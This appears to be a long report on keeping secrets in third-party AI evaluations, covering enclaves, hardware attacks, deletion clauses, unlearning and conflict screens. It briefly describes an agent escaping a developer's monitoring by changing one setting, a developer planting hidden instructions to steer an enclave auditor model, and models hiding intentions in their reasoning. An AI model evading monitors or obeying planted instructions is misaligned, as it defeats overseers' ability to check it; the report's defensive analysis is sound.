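In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both the developer and the evaluators held real secrets. The trial used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model that Google had already released. One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works. AVERI used prompts from a reserve that MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, had never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI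 Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer could not see | The test data, by design, although it was public | The prompts and the model's responses |
| What the evaluator could not see | The weights, by design, although they were public | The weights and some of the code that ran the model |
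| What one side still had to reveal | The evaluation code, to Anthropic; the model's structure, to the institute | Enough code for the other side to approve the run |
| Kind of test | Five rows of a biology benchmark | Private sets of harmful prompts |

AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff graded them. Trask and colleagues do not publish the scores, so the trial is evidence about secrecy but not about the model's safety.

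Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing for Google in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that the company cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper is more cautious. Google's engineers decided that running Gemini on open-source components alone would take too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only permitted operations, a limitation it knew about and accepted. Nobody outside Google can reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, because the builds require private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and the machine was in Google's cloud.

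AVERI therefore relied partly on Google to protect the prompts from Google itself, but it was still better protected than in an ordinary test. Somebody at Google would probably have had to subvert the system deliberately to read the prompts, whereas on a normal server a careless setting might let them into a training set. Accidental leaks are the more likely danger. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong signs that benchmark questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models.

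An evaluator that doesn't trust Google at all could ask for a machine at another cloud company and an attestation service that Google doesn't run. It would also want to know that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Google could publish a hash of the weights for each released version, and the enclave could check its model against that hash. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that even an arbitrary identification number for each version would help, since it would reveal nothing about how the model works.

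The trial used a single graphics chip, while the largest models need many, and data passing between chips creates new opportunities for leaks. It also did not show whether an evaluator can study a model's internals or fine-tune it without seeing the weights. Trask and colleagues say that lawyers and code reviewers, not computing speed, are now the main bottleneck. They hope that checking an enclave will one day be as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation, which may help standardise the legal and code approvals.

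### Looking inside the model

Evaluators who want white-box access need more than the model's answers. Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services, worked with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, to test whether such access is practical. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report running GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. A tool from the British institute copied out the model's activations as it ran.

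Running a model while copying its activations was 33 to 38 per cent slower in the enclave, compared with a slowdown of 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use. The enclave encrypts traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips, which adds a small delay to each transfer. Normally the processor sends a whole recorded sequence of operations as one instruction. The tool can't copy activations from a recorded sequence, so the processor has to send each operation separately, which adds the delay hundreds of times for each piece of text. The slowdown is probably acceptable for a safety audit. Better software could reduce it by recording the operations for layers that the evaluator isn't studying.

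The experiment tested speed. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so nobody had a reason to steal them. A tool that copies out activations also works well for stealing information about a model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper, proposes a standard interface that would let evaluators take measurements without reading the weights, and a controlled way to release the results. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

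### What an output limit can protect

A controlled exit can cap how much data leaves, which works very well for weights. If a developer lets an evaluator take out 1 MB a day and the weights fill 1 TB, a thief who used the entire allowance every day would need a million days, or about 2,700 years, to remove them all. GLM-5.1, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about 2,000 years.

Now suppose the secret is a training trick that takes 200 characters, or 200 bytes, to describe. The daily allowance has room for 5,000 such descriptions. Even if the developer cut the allowance to one byte a day, the trick would still leak within seven months, and in that time the evaluator could report almost nothing about the model.

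Yes-or-no answers are not safe either. If a rival suspects that the developer uses one of 1,000 published training methods, each answer to a well-chosen question rules out half of the remaining methods. Ten answers are enough to identify the right one.

Someone has to check what an enclave's output means as well as how long it is. For example, an evaluator's program could work out the model's hidden dimension inside the enclave and print it as a four-digit number. No size limit would catch that, but a reviewer who read the program beforehand might. Reviewers can also fix the output format in advance, for instance a score between 0 and 100 for each of ten categories, which leaves less room for a hidden message.

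Tight limits on how much data can leave an enclave make it harder for evaluators to support their findings. If each of the 1,300 or so transcripts behind METR and Redwood's Hugging Face report took up 100 KB, moving them out at 1 MB a day would take more than four months. The researchers could have analysed them inside an enclave, but investigators often learn what to look for only by reading, and each new question would need a new program and approval. An enclave therefore works much better for tests that evaluators can specify in advance than for investigations.

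### Flaws in the hardware

Enclaves have a long record of security holes, and Trask and colleagues listed several kinds in 2024. A side-channel attack works out a secret from indirect signs, such as how long an operation takes. Fault injection disturbs the chip, for example by changing its voltage, so that it makes an error the attacker can use. In microarchitectural data sampling, a program reads fragments of other programs' data from the processor's internal buffers. Manufacturers have fixed many of these flaws, but only after researchers found them.

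Physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a home-made device costing under $1,000. They placed the device between a server's memory and its motherboard and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The encryption scrambles the same value at the same address in the same way every time, so the researchers recovered secrets from patterns in the recording, including keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation for an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD do not promise that their enclaves will stop attacks of this kind.

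A remote evaluator or developer can't plug a device into the server, but the company that runs the data centre can, and that is the company the enclave is meant to guard against. If either side owns the data centre, the other side's material is at risk, whether that is the evaluator's questions or the developer's weights. A neutral data centre that neither side can enter would be safer, but it would bring back some of the trust in a third party that enclaves were supposed to remove. A developer might accept a small risk for a model it has already released, but not for the weights of its strongest unreleased one.

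### An AI auditor in the box

A capable AI model might be able to read a developer's emails and judge whether the developer broke a promise, which standard enclave tests cannot do. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued in 2025 that a trusted model in a constrained environment could act as the third party in computations that cryptography alone cannot handle in practice. For an audit, the developer and evaluator would put an open-weight model in an enclave, give it the developer's secret records and release only its verdict.

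An evaluator might want to know whether developer A trained a model on its own written reasoning, which could teach the model to hide its intentions there. The evaluator and A agree on the question, the instructions and the model that will read A's training records. The enclave then releases only a yes or no. The evaluator's staff learn nothing else about A's training, so they have no residual knowledge to take to A's rivals. A similar arrangement could have helped with METR's November report, whose redacted passages Anthropic would not show to a parliamentary committee. A model could check whether anything in the full text undermines the published conclusions.

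The developer can try to cheat by hiding text in its records that instructs the model to answer no. Because the model's weights are public, the developer can practise on its own copy until it finds wording that works. The program could choose one of several models at random when it starts, so that the same wording would have to work on all of them. Each side could also add a private filter that looks for planted instructions, as long as it can send out only a warning.

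Honest mistakes are also likely. The model might return a yes because it mistook an engineer's joke for a plan. The developer could submit evidence to correct the mistake, but the model would read that inside the enclave too, so the evaluator would be accepting a reversal it couldn't examine.

Most importantly, the model reads only the records it receives. If A leaves out the training run that broke the rule, the model can truthfully report that it found nothing. Someone with broad access to the company would have to check that the records were complete, and would learn secrets by doing so. The box might reduce the number of people who need to read sensitive records, or let embedded evaluators leave a routine check running when they go home, but it would not replace those evaluators.

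### The arms-control version

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades, and their solution is a precedent for releasing only a verdict. They want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead before a country dismantles it. The radiation coming out could confirm this, but a detailed measurement could also reveal the weapon's design. Their solution is an information barrier, which in arms control means a device rather than a set of rules inside an organisation. It measures the radiation and shows only a green or red light.

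In a joint project that began in 2007, Britain and Norway built a prototype information barrier to check for weapons-grade plutonium. The country that owns the warhead worries that the device will store the measurement, and the inspectors worry that it will always report a pass. One remedy is for the two sides to design the device together and build several identical copies. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and another to take apart. In an enclave, comparing hashes serves the same purpose as taking a copy apart, and it checks the same machine that runs the test.

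AI evaluators would have more trouble relying on a pass/fail light. Physicists know what ratio of plutonium isotopes marks weapons-grade material, and two governments can write that ratio into a treaty. Evaluators have not agreed on a measurement that separates a model that covertly pursues its own goals from one that does not, so they often need to see the evidence behind a verdict.

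## Returning or destroying the material

Most evaluators read the evidence themselves instead of leaving it in an enclave, so they still have copies when the evaluation ends. Their contracts usually require them to return or destroy those copies. An evaluator therefore has to find every copy, even though it may later need some of the evidence to defend its conclusions.

### What the clause requires

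A return-or-destroy clause normally sets a deadline, counted from the end of the contract or the owner's request, and requires someone senior to sign a certificate that the evaluator has complied. Business in Box's *Software Evaluation Template*, which is for companies trying out software, recommends a certificate within 10 business days. An evaluator whose backup system keeps copies for 90 days could not truthfully certify compliance that soon.

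Small differences in wording can affect when a developer can demand its material back and whether the evaluator may keep copies. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), which includes rules to help language models interpret contracts, gives two sample clauses. One applies on request or at termination, and adds that the recipient "shall not keep copies or duplicates thereof". The other applies only at termination and doesn't prohibit keeping copies. Under the paper's rules, a contract that requires return or destruction without prohibiting retention may leave open whether the recipient can keep anything. Developer A would want the explicit ban, and the right to request return or destruction before termination in case someone breaks into the evaluator's systems.

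The *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* from NIST, a US government agency, covers a research programme in which people test companies' chatbots on tasks such as planning meals. Each company keeps its chatbot on its own servers and gives NIST login credentials and software that connects to it. NIST must delete both the credentials and the software within 60 days of the end of the project. It may keep one copy in a secure place to show that it complied with laws and policies, including federal rules on keeping records.

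The duty to delete does not cover the chatbot's answers, the material that would most worry the developer of an unreleased model. The agreement classes these answers as non-proprietary, and NIST can publish anonymised logs and scores or share them with other companies in the programme. If a company withdraws, NIST must stop using its chatbot within 30 days but can keep using the answers it already has. Contractors receive the logs before anyone removes the testers' personal details, and the agreement neither sets a deadline for deleting the contractors' copies nor requires a certificate of deletion. These terms suit public research on meal planners, but an evaluator that used them for an unreleased model would have few obligations to the developer after the evaluation ended.

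Commercial agreements usually exempt automatic backups from the duty to return or destroy material until the system overwrites them, provided that nobody restores the files. Many also let the recipient's lawyers keep one copy in case of a dispute, and let the recipient keep whatever the law requires. The duty of secrecy should last as long as these copies do. If a contract ends that duty after three years but lets the evaluator's lawyers keep a copy indefinitely, the contract no longer protects that copy after the third year.

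Hurel and colleagues list data destruction requirements as a safeguard against model theft, but not against capability reconstruction or accidental exposure. The requirements seem better suited to those last two risks, because evaluators seldom hold a closed model's weights but often hold documents and transcripts that could help a rival or leak by mistake.

### What an evaluator would have to find

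Based on METR's account of its own systems, material from one evaluation would be spread across Slack channels, shared documents, the private copy of the code and the transcript platform. A central security system also collects logs from most of these services. The table applies typical contract wording to an evaluator with a similar setup.

| Material | Where it might be | Does typical wording cover it? |
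| --- | --- | --- |
| Files from the developer | Shared folders, laptops, email attachments | Yes |
| Transcripts and scores | Evaluation platform, spreadsheets | Only if the contract treats what the evaluator produces as confidential |
| Notes and chat messages | Notebooks, Slack, calendar entries | Usually, though people overlook them |
| Access keys | Password managers, configuration files, rented servers | Often not |
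| Private copies of code | Code storage services | Unclear if the code only hints at what the model can do |
| Backups | The evaluator's or a cloud company's servers | Usually exempt |
| Security logs | Monitoring system | Rarely |
| Prompts sent to outside AI services | The AI company's servers | Not directly, because that company did not sign the contract |
| Test suites inspired by the material | The evaluator's general code | Rarely |
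| Classifiers trained on the material | The evaluator's monitoring tools | Rarely |

Searching the project's own folders is not enough, as METR's misfiled transcripts showed. Subcontractors may also have copies. Hurel and colleagues mention an Anthropic contractor that left a folder open to the public containing guidance on which websites to use for fine-tuning the company's AI.

Deleting an access key from the evaluator's computers does not help if a thief has already copied it, so the developer should cancel the key itself. Hurel and colleagues suggest making keys expire automatically.

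An evaluator that used an outside AI service to analyse transcripts would have to ask the company running it to delete them, and the company might not be free to do so. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI kept no logs for them. This gives evaluators a stronger reason to use zero data retention than the developer's promise alone.

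Deciding what to do with test suites is difficult because they may be the most useful thing an evaluator takes away. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR found at Anthropic. The company's monitoring covered only activity that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could escape monitoring by changing one setting. A test for that flaw would be worth running at every other developer, but before METR published the flaw, the test would have revealed it. A contract could let the evaluator keep such tests once the developer has checked them for secrets, and set a deadline for that check so the developer can't block them by never replying.

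Contracts can treat a trained model separately from the data behind it. A Microsoft template for sharing training data requires the recipient to keep the data confidential but lets it distribute the trained model. A developer that wants to prevent such distribution has to ask for that restriction. US regulators have sometimes required companies to delete trained models. In 2021, the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company that had kept pictures from deactivated accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' photos.

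### Deleting files so that nobody can recover them

Ordinary deletion usually removes only the computer's reference to a file, and basic recovery software can bring the file back. The standard US reference on erasing data securely is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which replaced the 2014 version.

Methods of removing data from a device differ in how much effort it would take to get the data back. Clearing a device means overwriting or resetting it, which prevents recovery by someone who has only the device's normal controls. Purging prevents recovery even with the best laboratory techniques, but may leave the device usable. Destroying the device, for example by burning or melting it, also prevents laboratory recovery and makes the device unusable for storage.

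Overwriting is a poor way to erase modern solid-state drives, because they spread data over spare memory that the user can't reach. Chandramouli and Hibbard's July 2025 draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of memory, of which the user can reach only 900 GB. Overwriting all 900 GB could leave old data in the other 124 GB. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025) reports that overwriting may leave between 4 and 75 per cent of the data on solid-state drives intact. People used to compensate by overwriting a disk many times, in some cases 39, but the NIST guidance now advises against this because it adds very little protection.

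Evaluators also keep much of their material with cloud companies, whose disks they cannot purge or physically destroy. Cryptographic erasure may be the only workable method for this material. The evaluator encrypts everything before storing it and destroys the key when the job ends.

An evaluator that encrypts each developer's material with a separate key can make A's material unreadable by erasing A's key, without touching B's. This works on every encrypted copy at once, including copies in old backups that the evaluator has forgotten. Overwriting 10 TB of transcripts and logs at 200 MB a second would take about 14 hours for each copy, while a typical encryption key is 32 bytes long and can be erased in a fraction of a second. METR's encryption of certain sensitive documents would not be enough, because each evaluation's key would also have to cover its transcripts, notes and code.

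Cryptographic erasure fails if anyone saved the material unencrypted. A's key does not protect a paragraph of a transcript that a researcher pasted into Slack, or unencrypted notes, screenshots and temporary files. The guidance also rules out the method for a drive that was encrypted only after secrets were stored on it, because unencrypted traces may remain.

Cryptographic erasure also fails if a copy of the key survives. Cautious organisations back up their keys to avoid losing data, and a cloud company may hold a key for a customer. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on the method if a copy of the key exists elsewhere, unless the organisation is confident about how that copy was stored and managed. NIST said the final version clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable.

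### What would count as proof

When a contract requires a certificate of destruction, it is usually a letter stating that the evaluator has destroyed everything. The NIST guidance is more precise and calls for a separate certificate for each device, recording the serial number, the method and tool, how the result was checked, and the name and signature of the person responsible. According to BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, under the final version organisations should also document how they handled the keys in a cryptographic erasure.

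These details make a careless or false certificate easier to expose, but they describe only the devices listed. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn in their draft that if an organisation loses track of its devices, its records will show that it wiped particular ones but not that it wiped them all. Their certificate makes information about backups optional, but it should be compulsory for an evaluator, since forgotten copies are most likely to be in backups.

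A certificate of destruction is only as reliable as the person who signs it. In 2015, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data on its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later obtained certifications from both that they had destroyed the data, but in March 2018 it said it had received reports that some of the data still existed.

System logs are better evidence because a computer records events as they happen. They can show who deleted which folder and when. They are probably more useful before the deletion, when they can show who downloaded A's files and therefore which laptops to wipe. But some systems may not keep logs, and an administrator may be able to alter the logs unless a separate system stores a copy.

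In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a stricter test for small embedded devices, called a proof of secure erasure. The checker sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory. The device must then return either the data or a short result that it can calculate only if it holds all of the data. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that passes has no room left for the old contents.

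The proof works only if the checker knows the device's true size. The drive in the NIST example could pass a 900 GB test with 124 GB of old data still in place. The device must also be unable to store the random data on another machine during the test. Filling a 1 TB laptop over an office connection of one gigabit a second would take more than two hours. The test is feasible for a few laptops but not for cloud storage, because the evaluator cannot isolate a disk that it shares with other customers.

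Even a perfect proof of erasure would cover only the device being checked. Copying a file does not change the original, so examining an erased laptop can't show whether someone copied its contents to a memory stick the week before, and no test can rule out such a copy.

An enclave gives stronger assurance that no copy remains because its program is checked before the material arrives. If the attestation identifies a program that never exports A's documents, and the machine destroys its memory key at shutdown, the evaluator never had a readable copy. This assumes that the hardware is sound and that the reviewers read the program correctly. An enclave does not help if the evaluator has already received the documents.

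### Models that have learned from the material

Deletion gets harder when an evaluator has trained a model on the material. Suppose it used A's transcripts to train a classifier that labels answers as deceptive or not. After the evaluator deletes the transcripts, the classifier retains what it learned from them, which may include memorised passages.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. For language models, the usual approach is further training that discourages the model from using the information it should forget. There is only weak evidence that this removes the information rather than hiding it.

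In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied several unlearning methods to language models, then retrained the models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts, which nobody could have guessed from the first set. The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker may not need to do any training. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models they tested kept 21 per cent of the knowledge they should have lost. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 per cent.

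In 2025, Bruce Lee and colleagues reported that training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one makes the lost knowledge harder to recover. But this takes much of the compute that retraining would, and an evaluator's classifier is usually small, so the evaluator can delete it and train another without A's transcripts. A contract that accepts unlearning as destruction would protect A much less than one that requires deleting the model.

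Developers owe evaluators a similar duty, but their mistakes are harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues want companies to commit not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's questions and the model's answers without the evaluator's consent. They also suggest that evaluators add canary data, distinctive entries that would help reveal later whether a model had trained on the test. If the canary turns up in a leading model, the developer won't retrain the model from scratch for one test, so the evaluator will probably have to write new questions.

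### Evidence that someone may need to check

If an evaluator destroys the evidence for a published finding, nobody can check the finding again. If METR had to delete the evidence behind its November report on Anthropic, other experts could never look at it, even if Anthropic later agreed to let them.

Financial auditing is a precedent for requiring evaluators to keep material instead. In 2001, staff at Arthur Andersen shredded documents about their client Enron as investigators closed in, after managers had reminded them of the firm's policy on discarding files. US rules introduced after the scandal require auditors of listed companies to keep the relevant records for seven years, including documents that contradict their final conclusions.

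Developers have reasons to resist a rule like that. A stored copy can be stolen, and Charnock and colleagues point out that sharing internal documents may expose them to court demands. A developer may worry less about sharing an incident report if it knows the evaluator will delete its copy within 60 days. The contract should still suspend deletion when a lawsuit or investigation is likely, because destroying evidence at that point can be illegal.

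Charnock and colleagues list escrow, in which a third party holds the evaluator's notes and other sensitive material, as a possible term of an agreement. They also warn that the assessment could be less credible if the developer has too much control over an evaluator's notes or records. The main compromises avoid giving one party the ability to both read and destroy the evidence.

| Who keeps the evidence | Who can read it later | How it could disappear or leak |
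| --- | --- | --- |
| The evaluator keeps everything | The evaluator | Hackers or a court order could reach it |
| The developer keeps a sealed copy and the evaluator a fingerprint | Anyone the developer allows | The developer could lose or withhold it |
| A neutral custodian keeps a sealed copy | Whoever meets conditions agreed in advance | Hackers or a court order could reach the custodian |
| The evaluator keeps an encrypted copy and a custodian the key | Nobody without both | Either side could lose its half |

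The fingerprint is a hash, the same kind of short code that an enclave uses to identify its software. Before leaving, the evaluator computes a hash of each file and takes the list of hashes, while the files stay with the developer. If someone questions the finding two years later, the developer produces the files, and anyone with the list can recompute the hashes to check that the files haven't changed.

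This arrangement suits embedded evaluators, who work on the developer's machines and may have a tight limit on what they can take out. A list of hashes for all 1,300 or so transcripts behind the Hugging Face report would take up about 40 KB.

The evaluator has to compute the hashes itself, before the developer can edit the files. It also has to choose the files carefully, because a hash can't show that someone left out an important document. A hash can also reveal a short secret. If a file contains only A's release date, someone with the hash could find it by trying every date in the coming year. Adding a long random number to each file before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays with the file.

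The evaluator cannot use a fingerprint to force the developer to produce the evidence. The contract could specify how long the developer must keep the evidence, and let the evaluator say publicly if the developer fails to produce a matching copy. That would embarrass the developer, but the developer might still withhold the evidence if its contents were more embarrassing.

A custodian would be safer when the evidence is damaging, and giving the custodian only encrypted files, with the key held by someone else, would limit what it could leak. But keeping that key conflicts with cryptographic erasure, which works only if every copy of the key is destroyed. The parties could solve this with two keys. The evaluator would encrypt the evidence for its published findings with one key and leave those files with the custodian until an agreed date. It would encrypt everything else with the second key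 and destroy that key when the job ends. The evaluator should sort the material first, since a developer could assign the most awkward transcripts to the key due for destruction.

Seven years may be longer than AI evaluators need to keep evidence. Within two years, a training method could be obsolete, and few people may still rely on findings about a withdrawn model. But a finding that a developer broke its safety commitments could matter for much longer, so a single retention period for all the evidence would be a mistake.

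## What a screen can do after the secret has been seen

An evaluator can delete every file that developer A sent it and still employ a researcher who can describe A's training method from memory. Her residual knowledge matters most if the evaluator wants to assign her to evaluate A's rival, B. The usual safeguard is a screen, which keeps her away from some or all of the work on B. How well the screen protects A depends on how the secret would get out.

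She might tell B the secret deliberately, in return for a job or because she has fallen out with A. She might reveal it by accident, for example by asking B's engineers a question that would occur only to someone who knew the method. She might use it without realising, by suggesting to B an idea she believes is her own.

A contract helps most against deliberate disclosure, because the evaluator knows she is breaking it and can weigh the consequences. Separation helps most against slips, since she can't let anything slip to people she never meets. Unconscious use is harder to prevent, because her promise and her discretion can't help if she doesn't know she has anything to hold back. The only reliable protection against it is to keep her out of work where the idea would be useful.

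Courts and professional bodies have faced this problem in accounting, law and the soft drinks business, but none of the precedents they set concerned an AI evaluator.

### The English test

In 1996 the accounting firm KPMG began helping Prince Jefri Bolkiah, the youngest brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a major lawsuit. *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), a judgment of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, records that 168 of the firm's staff worked for him. They learned what he owned, where he kept it and which companies held it for him. KPMG also audited Brunei's state investment agency, which the prince had chaired. In July 1998, about two months after KPMG finished working for him, the agency asked the firm to trace large transfers out of the agency's funds, some of which might have gone to him. KPMG took the job without telling the prince.

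KPMG's barrier would look respectable in any evaluator's policy. The firm staffed the new project with about 50 people who confirmed that they knew nothing confidential about the prince, although 11 of them had done some work for him. Those in London worked in a restricted room in a separate building, and the project had its own servers. KPMG deleted the old project's electronic files and left the papers with its solicitors. The solicitors interviewed everyone on the new project and took sworn statements. They also contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, all of whom confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside the team. They could not trace another 23 who had left the firm.

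The judges still stopped KPMG from continuing, although nobody had shown that anything had leaked. Lord Millett, who gave the main reasons, held that a firm must keep a former client's information secret, and that taking all reasonable steps is not enough. If the information may be relevant to a new client with conflicting interests, the firm must show that there is no real risk of disclosure. A fanciful risk doesn't count, but the risk "need not be substantial", according to a case summary, *Conflicts of Duty with former Client*.

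CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) quotes a description of KPMG as "very experienced" with information barriers. KPMG's barrier was still inadequate because both teams were large, their members changed, and the firm had set it up for the occasion inside a single department. Lord Millett wanted barriers to be an established part of a firm, and listed their usual features as physical separation, regular training, records of every exception, compliance officers and disciplinary penalties. Lord Hope favored intervening early because, after a leak, it may be very hard to prove how the information got out and who received it.

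Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reported that the separation was supposed to extend even to dining areas, and that experts privately thought the guidelines could be almost impossible to follow inside a forensic accounting department. Three months after the Lords gave their reasons, the High Court, a lower court, applied them more flexibly in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999). The accounting firm Robson Rhodes was helping 659 investors in the Lloyd's insurance market sue another accounting firm, PKF, when it announced a merger with PKF.

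Only four people at Robson Rhodes had done the substantive work on the case, and one of them had since left. The investors still worried that somebody might reveal something through an innocent answer, or even a silence. Mr Justice Laddie agreed that the risk was real and said that nobody could predict how a mistake might happen. But he held that a barrier built after the problem arose was acceptable if it worked. He let the merger go ahead on condition that, until the lawsuits ended, the remaining three worked in different premises from everyone connected with the lawsuits and had no professional contact with them. He did not restrict social contact because he considered a leak at a party fanciful.

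METR's confidentiality policy would meet some of Lord Millett's requirements, since it applies to every job and includes training and a log of slips. Mr Justice Laddie's order would be harder to copy, because an evaluator with a few dozen staff can rarely put one researcher in a different building from B's team and end all professional contact between them. Remote work does make this separation easier than it was in 1999.

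Developer A also differs from Prince Jefri in knowing from the start that its evaluator works for rivals. Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind* discusses estate agents, who may act for competing sellers as long as they keep each seller's confidences. The courts treat this as an unwritten term of the contract, because sellers know how estate agents work. A court might likewise conclude that a developer that hires METR accepts that METR tests its competitors. It is much less clear that the developer accepts the same researcher testing both its model and a competitor's, so the contract should settle that.

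### American rules for people who change sides

Since 2009, the American Bar Association's model rules, which states adopt with their own changes, have allowed a firm to screen a new lawyer without her former client's consent. Suppose a lawyer who defended a drug company joins the firm that is suing it. The firm can stay on the case if it promptly screens her from it and gives her no share of the fee. It must also describe the screen to the drug company in writing, respond to its objections, and certify its compliance on request and when the screen ends. California does not accept a screen for a lawyer who played a substantial part in the same case.

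The model rule keeps the lawyer off the case entirely, rather than letting her work on it while ignoring what she knows. An evaluator could do the same if it had someone else to send to B, which is a problem when only one of its researchers can study a model's internals. The rule is also credible partly because a lawyer who breaches a screen risks her licence to practise, and AI evaluators don't have licences.

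If the evaluator tells A that it has screened a researcher from its work on B, it also reveals that B has a model in testing, which may itself be secret. The evaluator could instead promise A that the researcher will not look at training methods for any company on an agreed list of A's competitors, and certify this every few months without revealing which of them are its clients.

Patent litigation offers a more flexible rule. Each side's lawyers often see the other's technical secrets, and some of them also write patent applications for their own client. A lawyer who has read about a rival's unreleased product could unintentionally word her client's next application to cover that product. In *In re Deutsche Bank* (2010), the US appeals court that hears patent cases set out when a judge should bar such lawyers from patent work. The court quoted an earlier judgment's remark that it is "very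 difficult for the human mind to compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned".

Even so, the court did not want to bar every lawyer who had seen a secret. Financial data would not normally justify a bar, but technology still under development might, especially if its owner had not yet applied for a patent. A lawyer who decides what her client should try to patent is a greater risk than one who only oversees the staff. The bar's length and scope have to match the risk. A judge can also exempt a lawyer whose work is unlikely to involve such patent decisions, if losing her would hurt her client more than an accidental use of the secret would hurt the other side.

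The screen that best fits an evaluator's researcher is based on what she learned and what her next task would let her influence. Knowing company A's training method would disqualify her from some tasks at company B but hardly matter for others.

| Her next task | How A's method could reach B | A proportionate response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run a fixed set of tests on B's model | Through conversation with B's staff | Let her do it, but have colleagues deal with B |
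| Read B's training records to look for risks | Through her questions, and the topics she lingers on | Send someone else until the method is public or obsolete |
| Advise B on how to train its models more safely | As advice she believes is her own | Send someone else, and have a colleague on the clean team for A confirm that she had no part in it |
| Resign and train models for B | Through her daily work | The evaluator has no say, so A must rely on her duty of secrecy |

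The situation in the last row resembles *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, who ran PepsiCo's business in California, accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which sold the rival drinks Gatorade and Snapple. He knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans for the coming year. A federal appeals court upheld an order barring him from work on Quaker's drink pricing, marketing and distribution for about five months. The judges thought he would need an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information" to avoid relying on what he knew. They also counted his lack of candour about the move against him.

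The California court in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* rejected this approach because it gives an employer an after-the-fact non-compete clause that the employee never signed. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act similarly requires a judge who restricts someone's new job to have evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not merely evidence of what the person knows.

Redmond's situation was worse than that of a researcher who visits B to test its models, because he would have been making decisions that PepsiCo's secrets could improve. But his knowledge was mostly about a single year's plans, so a five-month order covered much of its useful life. By contrast, nobody can say in advance when a training method will stop being valuable. The California decision does not stop an evaluator from screening its own staff, because employers can decide who does which job.

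### Can people set aside what they know?

Judges should be good at ignoring information, because they regularly rule evidence inadmissible and then decide the case without it. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested 265 judges at five conferences for *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005). Each judge read several short cases. For each case, some judges got a version with information the law required them to disregard, and others got a version without it.

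| Information to disregard | Decisions by judges who never saw it | Decisions by judges who saw it and had to disregard it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award of $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| The plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average award of $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A plaintiff's damaging admission to his own lawyer | 56 per cent found for him | 29 per cent |
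| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | 49 per cent convicted | 20 per cent |
| An injured man's old fraud convictions | Average award of $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing | 78 months in prison | 85.9 months |
| What the police found in a search | 24 per cent thought the search justified | 28 per cent |
| A confession obtained after police denied a suspect a lawyer | 18 per cent convicted | 21 per cent |

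The judges seem to have ignored the search results and the confession, because the differences in those two rows are small enough to be chance. But the study could easily have missed a modest effect. If knowing the search result had changed the decisions by ten percentage points, the experiment would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting it. The effect of the fraud convictions was also borderline.

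These cases were hypothetical, and judges might try harder in real ones. Some may have been able to ignore the information but used it because they thought justice required it. Wistrich and colleagues think the better explanation is that the judges could not ignore it, especially in the case of the settlement demands. It is hard to see why a judge would think it just to award a plaintiff less money because he had privately asked for less than he deserved.

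In earlier experiments with mock jurors, people were better at ignoring information when they didn't need it to make a sound decision, when it wasn't vivid or emotional, when they weren't overloaded, and above all when they had some reason to doubt it. A researcher who knows that a training method worked at developer A has no reason to doubt it, and the knowledge is useful if she is trying to understand how developer B trains its models.

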